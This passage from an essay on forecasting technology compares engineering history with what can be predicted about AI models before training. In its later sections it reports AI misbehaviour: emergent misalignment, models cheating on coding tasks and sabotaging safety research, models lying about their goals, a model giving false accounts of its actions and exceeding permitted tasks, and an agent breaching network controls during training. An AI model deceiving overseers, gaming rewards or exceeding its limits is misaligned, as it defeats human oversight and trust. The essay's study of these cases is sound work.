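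Other forecasters disagree with the researchers and with one another. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), AGI forecasts from prediction markets and from models based on trends in computing power centre on the 2030s. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gave a median date for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with strong records on shorter-range questions. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The same forecasters predict scores on particular AI tests a few years ahead, which is easier.

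Part of the disagreement is about what would count. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews ran a small poll of 103 researchers, using a definition that required AI only to match a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% thought such AI already existed and 4% thought nobody could ever build it.

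## What the successful predictions had in common

Engineers and physicists have been much better at judging whether a device would work than at judging what else it would do, when it would arrive or what it would cost. The table scores the precedents on all four. "Partly predicted" means the forecasters were right on some important points and wrong on others. "Not attempted" means they left no prediction definite enough to score, and "open" means nobody can score the prediction yet.

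| Case | Feasibility | Performance | Behaviour | Social effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rockets, 1903 | Predicted | Partly predicted | Not attempted | Not attempted |
| Wright aircraft, 1903 | Predicted | Predicted | Partly predicted | Missed |
| First reactors, 1942–44 | Predicted | Predicted | Missed | Not attempted |
| First atomic bombs, 1945 | Predicted | Partly predicted | Partly predicted | Partly predicted |
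| Comet airliner, 1952 | Predicted | Predicted | Missed | Not attempted |
| Castle and Starfish tests, 1954–62 | Predicted | Partly predicted | Missed | Not attempted |
| Commercial reactors | Predicted | Partly predicted | Partly predicted | Missed |
| Space Shuttle, 1981 | Predicted | Partly predicted | Partly predicted | Missed |
| Laser fusion, 2009–22 | Predicted | Missed in 2012, predicted in 2022 | Missed | Missed |
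| Warheads since 1992 | Known from tests | Open | Open | Not attempted |
| Large quantum computers | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Molecular factories | Open | Open | Open | Open |

Many of these marks are judgement calls. The Wrights had learned from their gliders how to control an aircraft, but Orville found the front rudder of the 1903 machine so sensitive that it swung too far each time he moved it. Commercial reactors worked, but around 1980 American ones ran at under 60% of capacity, while planners had counted on about 80%. NASA had planned for dozens of Shuttle flights a year, but the fleet never made more than nine.

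The one partial success in the last column came from a committee of Chicago scientists under James Franck. In June 1945 they warned that using the bomb would start an arms race and that other countries might need only three or four years to overcome the American lead. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.

In all nine cases with a result, the forecasters were right about feasibility, but none of them fully predicted the device's other behaviour or its social effects.

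### Five conditions that helped

Tsiolkovsky could calculate what a rocket needed to reach orbit because physicists had already tested the conservation of momentum on other objects. If people have established a law independently of a device, they can use it to make predictions about the device before it exists. Lewis Strauss had no such law for the price of nuclear electricity, which depended on regulators, builders and interest rates.

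Prediction is also easier when engineers can test the parts separately. Los Alamos did so with its uranium bomb, and the United States dropped it without a full test. Physicists at the National Ignition Facility could test their laser separately, but only a full shot would show how far the capsule material mixed into the fuel at full speed.

Propeller designers could move from a three-foot model to a nine-foot propeller because they knew which ratio to hold constant. The navy scientists who scaled up a small Nevada fallout pattern to the size of Castle Bravo also had a rule, but it assumed that a large cloud differs from a small one only in size. A rule for scaling up is useful only if someone has checked that the same processes dominate at both sizes.

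A safety margin makes up for ignorance if it is in a quantity that matters. DuPont's extra fuel channels at Hanford provided such a margin, but the margins in Castle Bravo's fallout forecast applied to the wrong part of the cloud.

The last condition is feedback from earlier technologies of the same kind. Airliner makers have decades of flights and crash investigations to learn from. The Shuttle's engineers had flight data from similar aircraft only up to Mach 3, and their worst error appeared above Mach 10.

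A prediction can succeed without all five conditions. The uranium bomb, for example, had no family of earlier devices. The conditions support different kinds of claim. Laws and margins are often enough to show that a device can work, while tests of parts and scaling rules help predict how well it will work. For other behaviour, they mostly help with effects that someone already suspects. Complete devices in service reveal effects that nobody suspected, but the first device of a kind has no predecessors to learn from. This may be why the results in the behaviour column are so poor.

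### Why agreement inside the tested range says little outside it

In *A comprehensive framework for verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification in scientific computing*, Roy and Oberkampf (2011) distinguish a computer model's validation domain, the range in which it has been tested, from its application domain, where people want to use it. The application domain is often larger.

Suppose a steel rod on a bridge stretches by x + (x ÷ 20)⁶ millimetres under a load of x tonnes. Engineers use formulas of this shape for metals that begin to stretch permanently. Engineers testing the rod with loads up to 10 tonnes measure the stretch to within about 0.1 millimetres and draw a straight line through the results, which gives about 1 millimetre per tonne.

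| Load (tonnes) | Straight line (mm) | Real stretch (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 10.0 |
| 20 | 20 | 21 |
| 30 | 30 | 41 |
| 40 | 40 | 104 |

At 10 tonnes the line is wrong by less than 0.02 millimetres, which the instruments cannot detect. Ten more tests at the same loads would make the engineers more confident in the line but give them no evidence about its accuracy at 40 tonnes, because the measurements fit both formulas and the formulas differ detectably only at loads nobody has tested.

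Roy and Oberkampf propose a way to allow for this. Analysts measure the mismatch between model and experiment at each tested condition, fit a trend to the mismatches and extend it to the new condition. They then add a statistical allowance that grows with the distance from the tested conditions. In their example, which uses made-up measurements, the air in a wind tunnel must stay above 80 kelvin (about −193°C) or it may condense. A single run of the model gives 85.3 kelvin. Three experiments at lower pressures show mismatches of about 3 degrees, and the extended trend allows for up to 3.27 degrees at the working pressure. With this and the other uncertainties included, the chance of falling below 80 kelvin could be as high as 25%.

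That is a much better answer than 85.3 on its own. But the method would not work for the engineers with the steel rod. If they made ten tests between 1 and 10 tonnes, the allowance at 40 tonnes would be only about a millimetre, and the real error is 64 millimetres. The allowance is calculated from the scatter in the tests, and none of the tests shows the metal giving way. Roy and Oberkampf acknowledge that some errors in a model's assumptions are hard to identify, such as those that matter only after a very large extrapolation, or when someone damages or misuses the system.

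The US National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) concludes that declaring a model "validated" is unjustified without specifying which quantity it predicts, how accurately, and over what range of conditions. The quantity matters because a model can predict one well and another badly.

The council's committee also gives an example of why some extrapolations are safer than others. People drop a bowling ball, a baseball and a basketball from heights of up to 60 metres to predict how long a softball takes to fall 100 metres. One model ignores air resistance and adds a correction, fitted to the drops, that grows in proportion to the height. It fits the tested drops fairly well, but its predictions get worse for longer falls because in it balls never settle at a steady speed, as real ones do. Another model is more trustworthy at 100 metres because it includes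 air resistance, which matters at that height. A softball may still differ from the other balls in ways this model omits, such as the smoothness of its surface.

Known laws matter so much because they can cover technologies that have not been built. A new rocket may be far larger and faster than any before it and still operate well within the conditions in which physicists have tested the conservation of momentum. Without such laws, people need many comparisons of predictions with outcomes. In Norman, Oklahoma, 90% of daily high temperatures fell within 6°F of the official forecast made the day before. For the guess that tomorrow will be like today, the margin was 14°F. A resident can rely on the 6°F margin without knowing any meteorology, because it was checked on so many days.

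The boundary of a validation domain is harder to draw for a real device than for the rod, because a real device has many inputs and the rod has only one. According to the National Research Council, virtually any new problem with many inputs lies outside the tested range in some respect, and mathematics alone cannot settle whether the difference matters. Someone has to judge that a slightly denser ball will fall as the model predicts, or that reactor-made plutonium may not behave like plutonium from an accelerator. Much of an expert's knowledge about an unbuilt device consists of such judgements.

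### Where the failures cluster

Many of the worst errors came from a process that the forecasters had left out, such as the breakup of lithium-7 in Castle Bravo. Predictions about slower processes have failed in the same way. Models of groundwater at the Nevada Test Site treated plutonium as almost immobile because it binds to rock. In 1999, researchers reported finding plutonium 1.3 kilometres from the underground explosion that had produced it about thirty years earlier. It had attached to tiny particles that drift with the water. The council's committee cites this as a notable case of a process missing from a model.

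Other failures involved effects outside the device, such as the fallout on Rongelap and the satellites disabled by Starfish Prime. Designers can choose where they test a device, but its surroundings in use vary more than its parts do. For example, a bomb detonated on a coral reef spreads different debris than the same bomb detonated on a barge.

Rare failures are a separate difficulty, since engineers can rarely observe enough of them to check a calculation. The National Research Council gives the example of a system with 15 parts that fails if any one of them does. Each part has between a 0.2% and a 0.7% chance of failing. If every part is at the bottom of that range, the system fails 3% of the time, and if every part is at the top, it fails 10% of the time. Analysts can narrow this to between 6% and 7% by assuming that each part's true figure is equally likely to be anywhere in the range,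 independently of the others. The narrower range comes entirely from that assumption, which would be wrong if one bad batch of steel went into all 15 parts.

People's responses to machines caused trouble in several fields, including nuclear power at Three Mile Island and aviation with the 737 MAX. People also react to a technology once they know about it, by regulating it, copying it or refusing to buy it. Franck's committee did well partly because the reaction it predicted had a strong and obvious motive, since governments that had just seen an atomic bomb used would want their own.

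### The cases were chosen in hindsight

These conditions come from cases whose outcomes were already known, which is a serious weakness, especially for the feasibility column. In all nine settled cases the device eventually worked, so a perfect score was guaranteed. If experts declared 100 devices feasible and were right about 30, a historian who studied only the devices that people built would find 30 correct predictions and no errors.

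Failed projects often leave fewer records, but some are well documented. In January 1958 British physicists announced that their ZETA machine had probably produced fusion in a hot gas, and their laboratory's director, John Cockcroft, said he was 90% certain. They withdrew the claim within months, after finding that the neutrons they had detected came from instabilities in the gas. The United States spent about $1 billion over 15 years on a nuclear-powered aircraft before cancelling it in 1961. Engineers had run jet engines on heat from a reactor on the ground, so they had known laws and tested parts, but the crew's shielding was so heavy that it left hardly any margin in weight. Both failures fit the list, since the aircraft lacked margin and ZETA's physicists had little experience of gas in that state, but these two cases were also picked with the outcome known.

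Historians rarely write about a bridge that behaves as its engineers calculated, but they have written many books about Castle Bravo and the Comet, which did not. This selection probably makes engineers look worse in the behaviour column than they are, just as the feasibility column makes them look better, so we can't calculate a success rate from either column.

Comparing predictions within a single project avoids part of the problem, because the project's survival cannot explain why one prediction succeeded and another failed. The same laboratory used similar codes for laser fusion in 2012 and 2022, and the better forecast was based on recent shots of nearly the same design. The Shuttle's engineers predicted its lift better than the force on its nose, and only the force on its nose depended heavily on hot-air chemistry that their wind tunnels could not reproduce. These contrasts are better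 evidence for the conditions than the successes are. But the people who drew them already knew the outcomes, and with five loosely worded conditions and nine cases, a determined writer could probably make a different list of conditions fit the same cases.

A fairer test would follow the National Research Council's recommendation for models, which is to hold back some data, predict it and compare. Quantum computers can serve as the held-back case. If the conditions matter as much as they seem to, physicists' estimates of how many qubits a given kind of hardware needs to break RSA should be more accurate than the companies' predicted dates. The most damaging surprises should come from errors that hit many qubits at once, which tests on small patches reveal poorly.

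## What can be known about an AI model before it is trained

Before training a language model, developers can forecast quite accurately how well it will predict text. They can forecast only some of its abilities, and they have a poor record of foreseeing its other behaviour.

### How developers make a language model

A language model is a formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given some text, it produces a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Training sets the parameters in five steps:

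1. The developers choose the layout of the formula, called the architecture, and the number of parameters. They start the parameters at random values.
2. A computer runs the model on a passage of text and records the probability it gave to the token that actually came next.
3. The computer calculates the loss, which is the logarithmic score used for human forecasters (minus the natural logarithm of that probability), so a probability of 50% costs 0.69.
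4. It works out which way to nudge each parameter to lower the loss, and nudges them all slightly.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 over a huge collection of text, often trillions of tokens.

This stage is called pre-training. The developers then fine-tune the model on sample conversations so that it answers questions instead of continuing a text. They also use reinforcement learning, which scores the model's attempts at tasks and adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores may come from human ratings or an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

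| Stage | What developers choose | What they find out afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Architecture, size, text, computing power | The final loss and what the model can do |
| Fine-tuning | The sample conversations | Which habits spread beyond the samples |
| Reinforcement learning | The tasks and the scoring rule | How the model gets its score, including by cheating |

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AI systems are grown and not designed. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who studies the insides of such models, has long said something similar. Their main reason is that engineers understand the training procedure but not what it produces. Nobody chose the final parameter values, and nobody can read them to see why the model gave a particular answer. If a model behaves badly, developers usually train it further, and they then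 have to discover the side effects of that training too.

Trained systems may still be predictable in some ways. A farmer who has never designed a wheat plant can forecast the harvest from the area sown and the fertiliser used. Designed machines can also behave in ways nobody chose, as the de Havilland Comet airliner did when it crashed. But de Havilland's engineers knew what each part of the cabin was for, which helped investigators trace the crashes to metal fatigue and helped engineers change the design. Developers of a trained model don't have a similar account of what each part is for.

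### Forecasting the loss

Scaling laws are the best evidence that developers can predict something about a model in advance. These are formulas, fitted to many small training runs, that relate the loss to a model's size, data or computing power. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues used the simple form

loss = (C₀ ÷ C)^f,

where C is the amount of computation used in training and C₀ is a constant. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys later work and finds that nearly all studies using this form put f at about 0.05. Ten times as much computation then multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, which is a cut of 11%. Halving the loss would take about a million times as much.

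The best-known test of such a forecast is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The company predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of its own code kept out of the training data. It fitted the formula L = aC^b + c, where L is the loss and C is the computation used in training, to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results, and the final loss was very close to the prediction.

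The navy scientists who scaled up a Nevada fallout pattern to the size of Castle Bravo extrapolated over a similar ratio, and their prediction was badly wrong. OpenAI had an advantage because it could choose the conditions for both its small and large runs, and it had built its training system so that they would behave alike. Nobody could keep Bravo's cloud below the stratosphere. But outsiders cannot repeat OpenAI's forecast, because the company did not publish GPT-4's size or the computation used to train it.

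### The revision of 2022

A formula can fit its data well and still lead to poor decisions. Kaplan's group had concluded that a developer with ten times the computation should make the model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Companies followed this approach and trained very large models on relatively little text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but each was trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

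Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and found that size and data should grow at the same rate, so that ten times the computation means about 3.2 times as much of each. They attributed the earlier result partly to the learning rate, which sets the size of the nudges in step 4 and which developers normally reduce during training. Kaplan's group had used a schedule designed for long runs for every model. This made short runs look worse than necessary, so extra data seemed less useful than extra size.

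The new formula was

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is a floor that no model can go below because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for a model that is too small, and the third is the penalty for too little data. The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The table shows the losses they give if every model trains on the same kind of text. The last column converts the loss into the probability that the model typically gives to the correct next token.

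| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Calculated loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 2.00 | 13.5% |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.99 | 13.6% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 14.4% |
| Ten times Chinchilla's computation | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.86 | 15.5% |
| No limit on either | – | – | 1.69 | 18.5% |

The researchers predicted that Gopher's computing budget would have produced a better model if used to train one a quarter of the size on four times the data, and they tested this by training Chinchilla. It did better than Gopher on a wide range of tasks and scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, more than 7 points above Gopher. Chinchilla was more than four times the size of any model in the fit, so the prediction went beyond the range of the data.

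The floor is much less certain. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the fit, put it at about 1.82. The original and replicated fits predict losses for Chinchilla that differ by only about 2%, but they give considerably different estimates of how good a model could become with unlimited computation. As with the steel rod, formulas that give similar results within the measured range can differ beyond it.

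Developers no longer follow the 2022 recipe either. It recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter, but Meta reportedly trained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times that amount. This doesn't refute the formula, which minimizes the cost of training a model to a given loss. A company with millions of users also pays to run the model, and a smaller model trained on more tokens is cheaper to run.

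Scaling laws are still used, but they require careful work. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. Trying only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size revealed no reliable law, but trying 256 produced an accurate one. Small models are very sensitive to their settings, so a badly tuned run hides the trend. The paper warns that even with good tuning, small errors in the fit compound when the law is extrapolated far.

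### From loss to abilities

A model's loss does not show whether it can write a working program or diagnose an illness, which is what a customer wants to know. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which larger models had but small ones lacked, and which nobody could have predicted by extrapolating the small models' scores. The next year Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of these jumps in ability were a "mirage" produced by how researchers scored the answers.

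Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long, the model gets each token right with the same probability, and the marker gives credit only if all ten are right.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The ability in the first column improves steadily, while the exam score stays near zero and then rises sharply. Someone who measured the ability could have forecast the score. OpenAI made a similar forecast for GPT-4 on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. It averaged the logarithms of the pass rates of small models, which had used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and extrapolated to GPT-4. It also sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest.

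OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, however, because the method only works on problems that every small model solves at least occasionally. A developer therefore cannot use the method for tasks that every existing model fails completely, where a new ability would be most surprising. OpenAI also found a task on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

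Better measurement has removed some of the jumps but not all. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on some tasks begins to improve only once the loss falls below a threshold, and that this threshold remains when performance is measured continuously. Chance also plays a part. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that models of the same size, trained in the same way from different random starting values, may either solve a task reliably or fail it entirely, though larger models succeed more often. For such tasks, even the best possible forecast could give only a probability of success.

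Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier study in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably, but they also rely on a finding that models with the same loss have the same abilities if their pre-training data are the same. This would let a developer predict a new model's abilities from those of an older model with the same loss. It would not help with a model whose loss is lower than any before it, because there would be no older model to compare it with. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that models that used similar amounts of computation can also differ widely because of training after pre-training.

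People who forecast test scores by judgement have also been wrong. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters about AI progress, and in 2025 it scored the forecasts whose dates had passed. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI did so in July 2025. The experts' logarithmic score was better, at 2.5 against 3.8 (lower is better), but both were poor. Both groups also underestimated progress on several standard tests. These errors were all underestimates, but they came from the same few years and were not independent, so they are weaker evidence about the forecasters' general skill than the number of questions suggests.

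### Behaviour that nobody trained for

Claims about how trained models behave have a worse record than claims about their abilities. The clearest example is a 2025 experiment by Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole and did not mention it. When they then asked it about other subjects, it sometimes gave malicious advice or praised the Nazis, although nothing in the new training data concerned either. Asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, it listed leading Nazis and explained each choice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

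In control experiments, the effect disappeared when the answers contained secure code instead, and mostly disappeared when the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The effect therefore depended on both the insecure code and the implied deception of the user.

In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans said he knew of no theory that had predicted the result. His team had also run a small survey asking people to predict the outcome without telling them it was surprising, and they did not expect it. The survey directly tested whether specialists could foresee how a familiar kind of model would respond to a small change in training. It is modest evidence because it was small and run by the experiment's own team, but Evans thought the result surprised most researchers.

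In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study from OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues soon produced the same effect with bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and also with reinforcement learning. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice. In a more realistic case, models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks did not become broadly misaligned, but they did show more deception and more sabotage of oversight. Evans describes an experiment at Anthropic in which cheating on coding tasks did lead to broader misbehavior, including attempts to sabotage safety research. So researchers cannot yet predict how far a given bad habit will spread.

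Harmless training data can also make a model misaligned. *Position* (2026) reports an experiment with models fine-tuned on unusual aesthetic preferences. Of their 918 coherent answers to standard test questions, 54 (5.9%) were misaligned. Others had found a similar rate, 4%, after training on bad code.

Evans suggests that fine-tuning a model on sneaky code shifts it towards a generally malicious character because ordinary training text contains many such characters and hardly any who are kind in everything except Python programming. Wang and colleagues found some support for this in a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that they call a "toxic persona".

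Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, think the talk of personas is misleading. They measured how similar each test question was to the harmful training data, using numbers the model computed internally before it was trained on that data. The closer a question was to the data, the more malicious the trained model's answers were. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the average rank correlation between distance and malice was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 no relationship. For the original models it was −0.07. They also rewrote some of the training data in another format while keeping the content, for instance by turning medical advice into code. This cut the rate of misalignment by about half on average.

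If this holds up, emergent misalignment is partly predictable after all. But the correlation is between averages for groups of up to 20 questions, and Li's group reported it for the layer of each model where it was strongest, so predictions about single questions would be worse. They also used another AI model to grade malice, and its scores correlated with human ones at only about 0.6. Most importantly, the method needs the original model, so developers could use it to choose data for the last stages of training but could not use it before pre-training.

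The results of these experiments can depend on details of the training data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) first found that 40 examples of good financial advice could realign a misaligned model, which then resisted becoming misaligned again. However, the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that two models with similar overall rates of misalignment can misbehave in different ways, so predicting the rate would not be enough to predict the behaviour.

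### Estimating rare failures from small tests

Once a model exists, its developers can test it, but a few thousand test questions may miss a failure that happens once in a million uses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to estimate the risk of such failures before they appear. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce a refusal a thousand times and a dangerous answer once. The researchers measured each question's probability of causing a failure, rather than only recording whether it did, and then looked at how the highest probability rose as they tried more questions.

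Researchers have found that if p is the probability that the worst of n questions produces a dangerous answer, −log(−log p) rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of n. Suppose, for example, that the worst of 100 questions produces a dangerous answer once in 100,000 attempts, and the worst of 1,000 does so once in 1,000. If the line continued, the worst of 10,000 would do so 1.6% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 about 8% of the time. A developer would then know to expect some dangerous answers even after seeing none in ordinary testing.

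The researchers, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested this on Anthropic's models with requests for instructions for making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 questions, they forecast how likely the worst question among 10,000 to 90,000 was to get such instructions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. But the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten.

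The method assumes that the questions users ask resemble those in the test, and that the developer knows which failure to look for. A developer who used it to test a model only for chemical recipes would not have found out that the model praised Nazis. The method is a good way to measure a known risk, much as Segrè measured spontaneous fission once physicists suspected it.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of what it found in tests of the finished system. Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively in the tests than the previous version. It sometimes gave a false account of what it had done, and sometimes went beyond the tasks it had permission to do without checking. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than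 Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that it did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which nobody has named publicly.

Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off in which the company had to weigh the new model's greater persistence with difficult tasks, which developers call reduced "laziness", against the risk of unauthorised actions. The trade-off makes sense in hindsight, because a system that is better at getting past obstacles may also try to get past rules.

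The decision shows that even OpenAI, which had built a long series of similar models and released one only weeks earlier, could not tell from its training plans whether the model would pass its tests, and had to build it to find out. It does not prove that OpenAI was surprised, since a company may plan a release while knowing that the model could fail.

### Trials, as for drugs

Medicine often works without much design knowledge. Chemists find many drugs by screening thousands of compounds, and doctors prescribed lithium and general anaesthetics for decades without knowing exactly how they worked. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, so pharmacologists are bad at predicting from laboratory results which drugs will succeed. Patients trust the rest because companies test them in stages, first on a few dozen people, then on hundreds and then often on thousands.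 Perhaps staged testing could work for AI too.

Testing could in some ways work better for AI models than for drugs. Developers can copy a model exactly and ask it 100,000 questions in a day, which no drug company can do with patients. They can also repeat a question under identical conditions, or change one word of it.

Drug trials also have limits that apply to AI. By the calculation used for aircraft parts, a side effect that no one has in a trial of 3,000 patients may still affect up to about 1 in 1,000 people. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, after five years on the market, because it raised the risk of heart attacks.

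Other differences make AI harder to test than drugs. Unlike a drug, a model may change its behavior in response to signs that it is in a test. Evans describes models in Anthropic's experiment that, when asked about their goals, wrote in their private reasoning that they wanted as much reward as possible, then told the user that they wanted to be helpful. Testers could catch the lie by reading that reasoning, but Evans doubts that models will always reveal so much. The shelved Astra's inaccurate reports about its own actions pose a similar problem, because testers often rely on such reports.

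The first stage of a drug trial is safe for everyone outside it, because only the volunteers take the drug, but an AI model can cause harm while its developers are still training it. On 20 September 2026, according to Mint, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to work offline found a gap in the network controls during training and reached a public chatbot. The agent was a different model from GPT-6.1 Astra. Monitoring software raised an alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later.

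A new drug also usually spends years in trials, and a government agency decides whether to approve it. OpenAI tested GPT-6.1 Astra within weeks of releasing its predecessor and made the decision itself. Governments and companies could change both the speed of testing and who decides, but a third difference would be much harder to change. People's bodies work in broadly the same way from year to year, whereas each new model differs from the last and its users find new things to do with it.

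The comparison is therefore a good argument for staged testing, and for trusting a particular model in the uses the tests covered. It does not support claims made about a model before it is trained, just as a pharmacologist would not claim to know a drug's side effects from its formula alone.

### Whether interpretability could supply the design knowledge

Interpretability researchers examine a trained model's internal activity to try to find out how it works. If they succeeded, developers might learn what the parts of a model do, as engineers know what the parts of an aircraft do.

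Wang and colleagues show how far this has got. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activity inside a model into many separate patterns, each of which tends to appear with a particular kind of text. It gave them 2.1 million patterns for GPT-4o. They then worked in three steps:

1. They compared the model before and after harmful fine-tuning and picked the 1,000 patterns that had become most active.
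2. They artificially strengthened each pattern in the original model, to see whether it began to misbehave, and weakened it in the misaligned ones, to see whether they stopped.
3. They looked at the texts that most strongly activated the ten patterns with the largest effects.

The "toxic persona" had the strongest effect on misalignment. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. It also distinguished misaligned models from normal ones, sometimes before the team's ordinary tests found any bad answers.

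This is real knowledge of a mechanism, because the researchers changed something inside the model and its behaviour changed as they expected, but it may not be general. Li and colleagues examined a related claim, that models misaligned by different data share one internal "direction" of misalignment. The directions for models trained on bad medical and bad financial advice were very similar, at 0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical, but the figure for medical advice and insecure code was −0.04, or no similarity. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned, so an engineer who relied on that direction as a general control for bad behaviour would have made things worse.

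Interpretability also comes after training. Wang's group could find the persona pattern only because GPT-4o already existed and they had seen it misbehave. Looking inside a finished model could reveal a fault before anyone lets the model act, as Segrè's plutonium samples did for the gun design. That would be extremely valuable, but it would not tell a designer in advance which choices produce which results.

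Some of that knowledge may come from systematic trials like Durand and Lesley's propeller tests. Li's group ran similar trials when they changed the format of the training data but kept its content, as did Hoffmann's group when they trained 400 models to learn how to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and training data. Nobody has yet made a full catalogue of how models of many sizes behave after training on many kinds of data. It would be expensive, and it would apply only to models similar to those tested, just as the propeller curves applied only to similar propellers.

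## Claims about superhuman AI

A superhuman AI would lie outside the range of the models trained so far, so nobody can forecast its behaviour the way OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss. People on both sides of the debate still make confident claims about it, based on theorems, tests of weaker systems and comparisons with older machines.

### LeCun's jet engine

In TIME, Yann LeCun compared AI with the turbojet. He imagined engineers in 1960 building the first transatlantic jet, putting a thousand people on board without testing it and hoping that it doesn't blow up. He thinks people such as Eliezer Yudkowsky picture the arrival of superhuman AI this way, and that nobody would be so stupid. He added that it is easy to imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to fail, but that designing a reliable one took decades and real expertise. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a forum post, quotes him as expecting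 AI to become safe through "iterative refinement", as cars and aeroplanes did.

The early history of jet engines partly supports him. In the version TechSpot reported, he chose 1930, when turbojets "were not invented yet", but Frank Whittle, a British air force officer, applied for a patent on one that January. Engineers could calculate from such a design that the turbine blades would have to withstand great heat while spinning very fast. But they couldn't foresee everything. When Whittle first ran an engine, in 1937, it accelerated out of control even after he closed the fuel valve, because leaked fuel had collected inside it. He found the cause and corrected it.

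Engineers can refine a machine this way only if they survive its failures. TIME's editors added a note that thousands of passengers died while airliners were becoming safe. LeCun's comparison works for superhuman AI if its early failures are also limited, which he expects. Like him, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that designers will miss some faults, but they expect a point after which nobody will be able to correct a failure.

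### Narayanan and Kapoor on probabilities

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to estimates of the probability that AI will wipe out humanity. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Normal Tech, 2024), they consider three ways a forecaster could justify such an estimate to a sceptic.

One way to estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction is to generalize from similar past events. Car insurers do this well because they have records of many similar drivers. For extinction by AI, people have suggested comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these shows whether anyone can build superhuman AI or would lose control of it.

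A forecaster could also use a theory to estimate the risk. Astronomers can estimate the risk from huge asteroids, although nobody has seen one hit the Earth, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls with size. Narayanan and Kapoor think this works only because asteroids are purely physical systems. The risk from AI depends on future inventions and on what governments do.

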